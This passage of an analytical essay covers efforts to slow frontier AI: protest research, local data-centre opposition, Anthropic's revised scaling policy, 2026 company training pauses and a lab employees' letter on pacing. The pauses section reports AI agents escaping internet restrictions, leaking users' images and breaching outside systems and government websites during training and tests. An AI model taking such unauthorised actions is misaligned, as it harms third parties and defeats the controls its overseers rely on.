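A 2024 field study, *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, found a similar effect of disruptive tactics. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 British people before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity. The researchers could not control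 who heard about the protests, so something else may have caused both changes.

The extreme group itself usually pays for this. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma*, published in 2020, that extreme protest reduces support for the movement behind it. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, shows how the two effects can combine. The public disliked its tactics and the group itself said it had failed. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest and that took part in the Just Stop Oil research, credits it with drawing attention to insulation and letting moderate groups win real changes, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

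Leicht knows this research and argues that AI safety would get the harm without the benefit. Moderates gain only if people can tell them apart from the radicals, and he thinks the public knows too little about AI safety to do so. For example, one commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post warned that no disclaimer would stop people from crediting or blaming each of the two PauseAI organisations for what the other did. Such confusion would be worse if violence were involved. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist linked to another group, Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, but a newspaper reader might well have confused the two groups.

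Pull the Plug's direct action, such as shouting at a dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak, is mild by the standards of these studies. It will probably help PauseAI a little or have no effect. PauseAI refuses to break the law and tries to look mainstream, so it is well placed to be the moderate group that benefits. However, these studies all report changes in people's sympathies, and none measured whether a legislature then passed the moderates' law.

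Research on AI protest itself has barely begun. In a 2025 report quoted by Transformer, Social Change Lab found most AI safety advocacy "insider-focused" and argued that social movements might suit a technology that changes fast and unpredictably. In later work, which Transformer saw before publication, the group found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. That finding could help campaigners choose which issues to raise, but it doesn't address how detailed their demands should be. Almost the only evidence on that so far comes from marchers' own accounts, like Sloan's.

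### How a demand becomes a norm

PauseAI hopes eventually to change norms so that continuing to build frontier AI without a treaty would seem shameful. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), describes how such changes happen between states and divides the life of a norm into three stages.

1. **Emergence.** Committed individuals, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of governments that some practice is wrong.
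2. **Cascade.** Once enough governments have accepted the norm, the rest follow quickly, often because they want to be thought respectable. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this tipping point rarely comes before a third of states have joined.
3. **Internalisation.** People take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Few governments now debate whether women should vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that every norm entrepreneur working internationally needs an organisation to work from, such as a campaign group or a UN agency. States usually also have to write the norm into international rules before it can reach a tipping point, because the rules make clear what counts as a violation and how other states should respond. But they do not treat this second step as strictly necessary. Women's suffrage spread through many countries before any international treaty required it.

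So their account gives more support to "more if" and "sooner if" than to "only if". An entrepreneur can begin with a moral claim and the rules can follow, as happened in the campaign against landmines, one of their examples. Campaigners demanded a complete ban from 1992, and in 1997 governments signed a treaty with definitions and deadlines that Austrian diplomats had first drafted. But the campaigners had chosen a demand that was easy to turn into law, because landmines are physical objects and governments can count and destroy their stocks.

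Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states are critical, meaning that their absence would defeat the purpose of the norm. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but it still saved people in the countries that did. If a third of the world's governments signed a treaty on superintelligence, the norm could reach the usual tipping point without covering the companies that build frontier AI. PauseAI's branches in Europe and Australia can bring about a pause only if their governments persuade the United States and China.

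## Local opposition to data centres

People who object to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI, have stopped far more than people marching for a pause in AI development have. By the lower of two recent counts, they halted American projects worth $64 billion between July and September 2026. Few of them were trying to make AI safer. They did not have to propose an institution, because data centre developers already need permission from several.

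### Who can refuse a data centre

A large data centre usually needs land zoned for it, which city councils and zoning boards control; a connection to the electricity grid, which grid operators and utility regulators control; and environmental permits for its construction and generators, which state agencies control. Each is a veto point, as the EU's approval procedure was for modified crops, because a single refusal can stop the project.

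The authority that matters most varies from place to place. Texas counties, for example, generally cannot zone land. Collins, in *Abbott puts the brakes on data center permits*, describes Caldwell County, where one developer plans a campus of roughly 3,000 acres and the state's environmental agency, not the county, rules on emergency generators, on-site power and water.

"No data centre here" is a more complete demand than it sounds. It forbids one building on one site, and existing law covers most of the rest. The council decides whether to allow the building, anyone driving past can see whether construction has begun, and a court can stop a developer who builds without permission. The demand's weak point is its exit condition, because a developer can often apply again. The Brockovich Report's *Another One Bites The Dust* noted that when the applicant behind an eight-building campus near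 Brighton, Colorado, withdrew, nothing prevented it or anyone else from applying for the same site later.

### From objection to decision in Menomonie

Menomonie is a Wisconsin city of about 17,000 people. UA.News' *Menomonie, US, suspends $1.6 billion data center project*, a summary of Guardian reporting, gives enough dates to follow the dispute there from the start.

1. In February 2024 two city officials signed non-disclosure agreements with Balloonist LLC, which wanted to build a 320-acre complex.
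2. That April the council widened the definition of warehousing in the local code to include places that store and process digital data. This cleared the way for a data centre, though it is unclear whether council members knew of the project.
3. In March 2025 the council approved a preliminary agreement with Balloonist at a closed meeting.
4. Residents learned of the plan that summer, when it came before a council meeting. They worried about noise, the power grid and their private wells. After a vote to annex the land and change its designation, they wrote to officials and protested.
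5. The mayor, Randy Knaak, halted the project with a memorandum that called it unsuitable for the city.
6. In January 2026 the council unanimously repealed its wider definition of warehousing and adopted separate rules for data centres, so any developer now has to submit a new application.

The residents won by getting their council to reverse a change it had made to a definition less than two years before. The project is on hold but has not been formally cancelled. Most council members had not known which technology company was paying for it, so they could hardly have judged how the company would use the computers.

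Other councils have moved faster. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) describes a February meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, where more than 300 people packed into a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the permitted uses of a site, less than two weeks after the proposal became public.

### How much opponents have stopped

At least three organisations track American data centre projects affected by local opposition, and they count different things. Data Center Watch, a research initiative of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It published its first-quarter figures in *Q1 2026* (2026), and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported those for the second quarter. Heatmap Pro, a market intelligence service, surveys officials, regulatory filings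 and local media for projects cancelled after sustained local opposition, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). A third firm, Relae, counts projects that community pushback has stopped, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Counter | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
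| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion | Heatmap News |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion | Heatmap News |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

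Heatmap's total is twice Relae's for the same three months. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Data Center Watch's totals may be too high, because they include projects that are only delayed. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years.

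Power constraints and equipment shortages can also stop a data centre. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that developers planned to complete 140 projects in 2026, and that in February the research firm Sightline Climate expected delays to between 30 and 50 percent of them. Sightline attributed the delays to power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition. A developer who withdraws from a town where residents are protesting may therefore be leaving because it cannot get transformers. Of the 16 projects in Relae's breakdown, local governments formally denied seven and blocked four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, and the cause of those withdrawals is less certain.

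Even so, local opposition has clearly grown. Relae counted only seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites an August poll in which 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, when a year earlier they had been roughly split. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that on 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40.

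### The Texas pause

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, but on 3 August 2026 he ordered a pause on new grid approvals for data centres. The Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, were to audit every data centre seeking a connection before any could move forward. ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts at the time, more than five times the record demand on its grid.

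The Office of the Texas Governor's press release *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what each project had to disclose: its public subsidies, power supply, water use and cooling, measures to protect neighbours, and owners. Nothing on the list concerns what the computers would be used for. Regulators had reason to demand answers. Only 28 of the 377 firms they had already asked about water and power had replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

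The pause was narrower than it sounded. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), a report by KUT News, explains that it mostly applied to about 300 large projects, each asking for at least 75 megawatts, that ERCOT was considering for its first joint study. It exempted:

- data centres with their own power plants, such as one for Microsoft that Chevron plans to supply with gas-fired electricity;
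- medium-sized centres, using 25 to 75 megawatts, which only had to complete a survey;
- smaller centres, which did not even have to do that;
- areas outside ERCOT's grid, including El Paso and parts of East Texas and the Panhandle.

Sid Miller, Texas's agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle". Even the projects it covered may have lost little time. ERCOT had already planned to check that they had land and permits while it studied how much electricity each could have. The check now had to come first, but the study was still expected to finish in April 2027.

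On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT had finished. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that he set no fixed end date. The halt closed part of the gap for projects off the grid, because a gas plant needs an air permit. But in October two campaign groups noticed that the agency was still clearing some construction permits. The agency said it had suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper.

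Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Two weeks later the agency resumed its normal reviews. According to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story reprinted by La Nación, Abbott's office had told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. ERCOT had not yet reported its findings. The pause therefore depended on the information being collected, not on what it showed, and the office that had ordered the pause decided when that condition was met.

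The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to SpaceX, which also owns a frontier AI laboratory, for a $24 billion data centre (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, 2026). By 3 December, 95% of the audited projects had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 had said they were open to publishing their answers (KEDT, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*, 2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it a week later. Hinojosa takes office in January and may then begin a second pause.

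### A brake on computing power or a change of address

If opponents reduce the total amount of computing power, they may slow frontier AI without ever mentioning it. There is a hint that they do. *Data Centers on the Ballot* cites early commentary that data centres already operating or fully approved are becoming more valuable, as one would expect if new capacity were getting scarcer. If developers could easily build elsewhere, a refusal in one town would do little for the value of a site in another. However, the article is advice for developers and investors, and it gives this as an early impression.

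Moving abroad does not entirely avoid local opposition. The research firm STL Partners estimates that public opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of investment in Europe, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. Officials in Seoul announced that proposed sites would need the consent of most residents within 200 metres.

Slowing AI by blocking data centres would affect cautious and careless developers alike. It would also be less likely than a pause in training to create an overhang, because chips can't be used without a building and electricity. But if it slowed only American laboratories, Shulman's objection to a unilateral pause would apply too.

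The other reading is that opponents mainly change where data centres go. Developers often propose more than they intend to build. The chairman of the Texas utility commission said of the projects in ERCOT's queue that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", and Texas now makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. A company that wants one data centre and applies in three places loses little if one refuses, but a count of cancellations would include the refused plan's full value. For the same reason, it would be wrong to subtract Heatmap's $260 billion from the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to spend in 2026.

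The largest projects have also kept growing. Six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, were complete by September. Kern reports that the research group Epoch AI puts the six buildings' capacity at 618 megawatts and estimates that the other two came online around 1 November, during the Texas freeze. Many of November's ballot measures set a cap of 25 megawatts, about a quarter of the capacity of one Abilene building. Such a cap would keep a similar campus out of a town but wouldn't affect the existing campus in Abilene.

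Neither reading is proven. The published totals record sites and dollars, so they don't show whether a refused project moved elsewhere or whether a laboratory delayed a training run for lack of space. A shortage might not affect training first, since a laboratory short of computers could limit customers' use and keep training its next model.

### Noise, water and the wrong test

Zoning boards would be a poor safeguard against dangerous AI even if they did limit computing power, because they don't assess whether the AI is dangerous. Data Center Watch's first report found that opposition was largely driven by local concerns, commonly utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. The 27,000-square-foot building in New Brunswick was tiny by industry standards and would have been an unlikely place to train a frontier model, much less likely than the Abilene campus.

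Developers can also remove most of these objections by installing cooling that reuses its water, building their own power plants, or paying residents. In Pennsylvania, a resident said that developers still pursuing a rejected project had offered households $10,000 each, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*. In October, President Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend", according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). These measures may help a company get its data centre built, but they will not make the models it trains there any safer.

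The laws that have followed the protests deal with the same complaints. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. The same month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state permits for centres drawing 50 megawatts or more. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. Rules followed refusal, as Elmore would expect, but rules about electricity bills may make data centres easier to accept. Sanders's March bill is different because it would halt construction to gain leverage over what happens inside data centres.

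Campaigners against frontier AI could try the same thing locally by asking a council to refuse a data centre because of the models a company might train there. That would be risky for the council, because councils are generally expected under land-use law to give reasons connected with the land, and developers do sue. A Pennsylvania congressman has introduced a bill to protect municipalities from federal lawsuits over rejected data centres. A council that shared the campaigners' fears would be safer basing its refusal on a land-use reason such as noise.

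Opponents of data centres, like opponents of modified crops, needed only a body that could refuse permission. But that body decides by its own criteria, so its refusals improve safety only if those criteria happen to reflect the danger. Nobody in the United States needs a permit to start a training run. Until a legislature requires one, opponents of frontier AI have no equivalent of the Menomonie council to hear their objection.

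## Company promises to stop

For now, only the company that wants to do a training run can refuse it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop under conditions it wrote down in advance, then withdrew most of that promise in February 2026. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work anyway.

### The 2023 promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2, which meant the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe yet. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded half the time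 on tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

Each level required its own precautions. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could put those precautions in place. The procedure had five steps.

1. Anthropic would test for the next level's abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips.
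2. It would aim to make the tests trigger early, leaving room for about a sixfold increase before the model became dangerous.
3. If a test triggered and the precautions were not ready, training would stop while staff checked for a false alarm.
4. If the alarm was real, training would resume only after Anthropic had defined the next level and put its precautions in place.
5. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and executives would consider deleting them.

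Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy.

This promise was more detailed than almost any campaigner's demand, covering what would trigger a stop and what would end one. But it did not set up an institution outside the company. Anthropic's own staff ran the tests, one of its officers reported to its board, and the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board. There was no penalty for a breach. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

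### What version 3.0 changed

The pledge survived several revisions. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declines to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It now promises to delay development only for "highly capable" models, and even then the promise depends on what its rivals are doing. These models are roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

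| Situation when Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every rival | Pause | Delay for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause | No duty to delay |

The new policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait in the situation in the last row, where a laboratory has the strongest reason to race.

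In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose, its board and the Trust must both approve. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, and version 3.2 gave the Trust power to approve the outside reviewers. In July, Anthropic kept its refusal to commit unilaterally in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Outsiders can now learn more about Anthropic's models, although they can hold the company to fewer commitments.

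### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. This is close to Shulman's argument against a unilateral pause, except that here a company applies it to itself.

Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. First, the tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high, and stronger models were available before such studies finished. Second, the federal government had shown little interest in safety. Third, one company might be unable to take some of the precautions for higher levels.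 Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

Critics focused on the lost pledge. Semafor's February 2026 headline was "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", and Transformer's was "The end of voluntary pauses".

Anthropic says its old policy had some success in influencing other developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, as part of what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look responsible. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, agrees in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So a promise with no outside enforcer contributed to binding rules, as Elmore's side would expect. But as Anthropic describes them, these laws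 require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which is much less than requiring them to stop.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, and so encourages its rivals to do both. He considers its safety standards "woefully inadequate", so on his view the racing does more harm than the standards do good. The size of the net harm depends on how much safer the rivals become by copying Anthropic, which nobody has measured.

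### Competition or bad drafting?

Anthropic withdrew its promise before competition made it hard to keep. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The withdrawal therefore doesn't show that a promise without an institution fails under competition.

Anthropic mostly kept its promise while doing so was easy. It introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 and says the burden was reasonable. But it also adjusted the rules. That same month, it widened the group of insiders its level 3 security was not required to stop. In 2024, it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. These changes were small and Anthropic disclosed them, but they show how easily a company can revise a rule that only it enforces.

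Bad drafting explains part of the failure. Anthropic had left the levels above 3 largely undefined, and its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Clearer thresholds would have made it more obvious when Anthropic had to stop, but they would not have removed the fear of falling behind.

It might have helped if the 2023 policy had required the Trust's consent, or a year's notice, before the company could weaken it. Either requirement would have taken part of the decision away from the company's management, which amounts to building a small institution. The case is only one promise by one company, but it gives some support to the view that an expensive promise needs an enforcer other than the company that made it, though the enforcer does not have to be a government.

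### The pauses of 2026

Transformer's headline soon looked premature. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, Axios reported that Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, described a slowdown in releases as well.

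According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for two weeks during the August halt the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Brockman later said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects as well so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

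In a broader halt in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after further breaches. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes two of them. In one, an agent on a training task got around its internet restrictions, reached a public chatbot service and caused a leak of users' images. In the other, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Webtekno, it was still unclear on 1 December whether the halt had ended.

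Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic also paused some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests.

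On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that better protect its model weights from theft. Anthropic says no security incident prompted the delay, which makes it an exception among the pauses of 2026.

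### What the pauses have in common

In every case, the company decided what to stop, when to stop and when to restart. No outside body could order a longer halt, and none appears to have confirmed that the work had stopped.

OpenAI has started to report how its models' perplexity changes over time, and a real slowdown in training might one day show up in those figures. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

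Outsiders also can't easily tell why a company has slowed down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI short of computing power, and that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing a training run can free up computers for customers. There is no evidence that this was OpenAI's motive, but a company short of computing power has a commercial reason to pause as well as a safety one.

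In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop when a test gave early warning, before a model became dangerous. Most of these pauses came later than that. OpenAI, for example, stopped after its agents had broken into other people's systems. Its condition for resuming training in September was confidence in its safeguards, which is looser than a list of required precautions.

However, the pauses did happen, while the 2023 promise may never have stopped anything. Anthropic's review of the old policy credits it with stronger safeguards but mentions no halt in training. In the two-developer game, an incident temporarily raises k, the cost of racing, even without an institution, because another breach would be embarrassing and expensive while the company is under scrutiny. But the effect may fade once the company has fixed the immediate problem, and a danger that took years to fix would require a far longer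 pause than any company has tried.

The pauses also weaken the claim that competition prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. OpenAI says its September halt came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and Anthropic kept releasing new models that autumn. Yet OpenAI remained one of the leading developers. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its own delay, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days and was worth around $1.3 trillion. Investors may have approved of the caution or thought that six weeks would hardly matter. Either way, these cases are evidence only that a laboratory can withstand a short pause.

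### Shutting down as a signal

If a short pause does a company little harm, it reveals little about how worried the company is. Closing for good would be much harder to dismiss as a sign of worry. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a LessWrong post, proposes that any one of the leading companies should close and announce that it does not know how to make its product safe and does not want to be responsible for human extinction.

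The argument for a shutdown is that governments would have to take notice if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business over the risk of extinction, and that other laboratories might reconsider. At least three have said something like "we might prefer to slow down, but the others would carry on recklessly", and a shutdown would show them that one of the others was willing to stop. The author thinks a shutdown would probably not bring about regulation or a joint slowdown by itself, but prefers it to racing ahead while doing a little safety research.

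Several commenters objected that rivals would gain. One imagined an unscrupulous chief executive seeking investment the next day by saying that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, but that their own company's new safety technique solved the problem. Customers would move to the remaining companies, some of which might be less careful. Others thought the public would wrongly assume that the company had closed because it was losing.

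The author replies that the world would lose little, because the companies' safety research does not do much to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. A company could also spend its remaining money on safety research and international coordination instead of closing at once. It could study existing models and negotiate access to its rivals' newer ones.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much a careful company contributes to safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shutdown would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it persuaded governments to act, and raise it by 1 point if it failed, because a careful developer would be gone. The shutdown would then be worthwhile if it had more than about a 9% chance of succeeding. If losing the careful developer raised the risk by 5 points instead, the shutdown would need more than about a 33% chance. Someone can therefore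 expect a shutdown to fail and still reasonably support it, if the company's safety work is not worth much.

A company might not be able to close even if it chose to. One commenter thought the US government would demand the models, chips and research for national security, though the author gave about even odds that it wouldn't. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but announced no plan to close the company, so another commenter's claim that the board had tried to shut it down is misleading. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The episode still suggests that employees and a rich partner could continue the work elsewhere.

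Nobody in the discussion could find a company, even a tobacco company, that had closed for comparable reasons. The nearest example was Patagonia, a clothing company that stayed in business after its owners gave most of its shares to a non-profit in 2022.

A more practical suggestion from the comments is that a company could stop building more capable models but keep selling the ones it has. Anthropic, for example, could stop at its Mythos 5 model, or make its current series the last one it pretrains. This would be a weaker signal than closing but more convincing than a six-week delay, and the company would keep its income, its researchers and the option to change its mind.

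The post ends by asking anyone who thinks a careful company should shut down in some circumstances, but not yet, what those circumstances are and how anyone would know they had arrived. The 2023 policy was an attempt to answer this. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", but he gave no test for deciding that.

### A promise that depends on the others

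In March 2026, protesters asked for a conditional pause, in which a company promises to stop only if the others do. This addresses Anthropic's main objection to its old policy, which was that it could have to stop alone.

Such a promise could work even when racing carries little penalty. In the two-developer game, if k is 0.5, a developer that races while the other holds back gets 3.5 instead of 3. But if the other soon found out and resumed racing, each would get 0.5 again. The promise would be worth little if a developer could hide its cheating.

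In its current policy, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards if all those with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. A promise from them to contain it later is not enough. If every laboratory adopted this rule, each could wait indefinitely for the others to go first. Chief executives could avoid this by signing a promise to pause on an agreed date if all the others had signed too.

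No company appears to have promised to stop if its rivals do. Altman came closest in September, when he proposed negotiating, telling employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Siddiqui. In November OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and it asked every frontier laboratory to be willing to say the same. But this commitment depends on OpenAI's own judgement of the danger, not on whether its rivals stop.

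Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A conditional pause would fit well in that framework. Anthropic would have to specify which other laboratories must also stop, since any laboratory left off the list could carry on, and any that refused to sign could prevent the pause. It would also need a way to check whether the others had stopped.

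## The 2026 request for the means to slow AI down

A conditional pause needs some way for each laboratory to check on the others, and nobody has built one. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the laboratories asked the US government to help. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for the means to slow AI down but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Most campaigners had told the companies to slow down without saying how anyone would manage it.

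### The request and the people who signed it

The statement is about 150 words long. The signatories write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask only that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier.

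Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the request, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode is the youth organisation that Leicht prefers to a mass movement.

A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared slightly higher counts from that evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

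| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated |
| Others | 18 | Not calculated |

The shares are rough. For example, Trask divided Google's signatories, who include a security officer at Google Cloud, by about 10,000 people, far fewer than Google employs. Senior staff were more likely to sign than these averages suggest. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the list had grown to 1,324 names by 2 August and included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start his own laboratory. Mowshowitz noticed that the laboratory SpaceX acquired with xAI was conspicuously absent.

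Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

One commenter on Mowshowitz's post saw it as a weakness that the letter was not a staff revolt. He argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, but that this one tries to change government policy, and physicists who signed letters against nuclear weapons had little success at that. Another commenter, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed, saying that politicians know they can't judge what matters in AI, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

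The endorsements also committed the companies to very little. In the same weeks, OpenAI signed a letter organised by Microsoft opposing government limits on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify). A company can consistently support both letters, but whoever designs the tools for pacing AI will have to decide what to do about models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. Endorsing either letter did not require OpenAI to take a position on that.

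### A call for institutions without a design

The statement answers the five questions to put to a demand even less fully than the 2023 pause letter did. It forbids nothing, so there is not yet any compliance to check, violation to punish or restriction to lift. The phrase "governance tools" implies some institution, but the signatories leave its design to an international effort that does not exist. Lauren Deason, who evaluates models at Meta, signed but noted that "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means.

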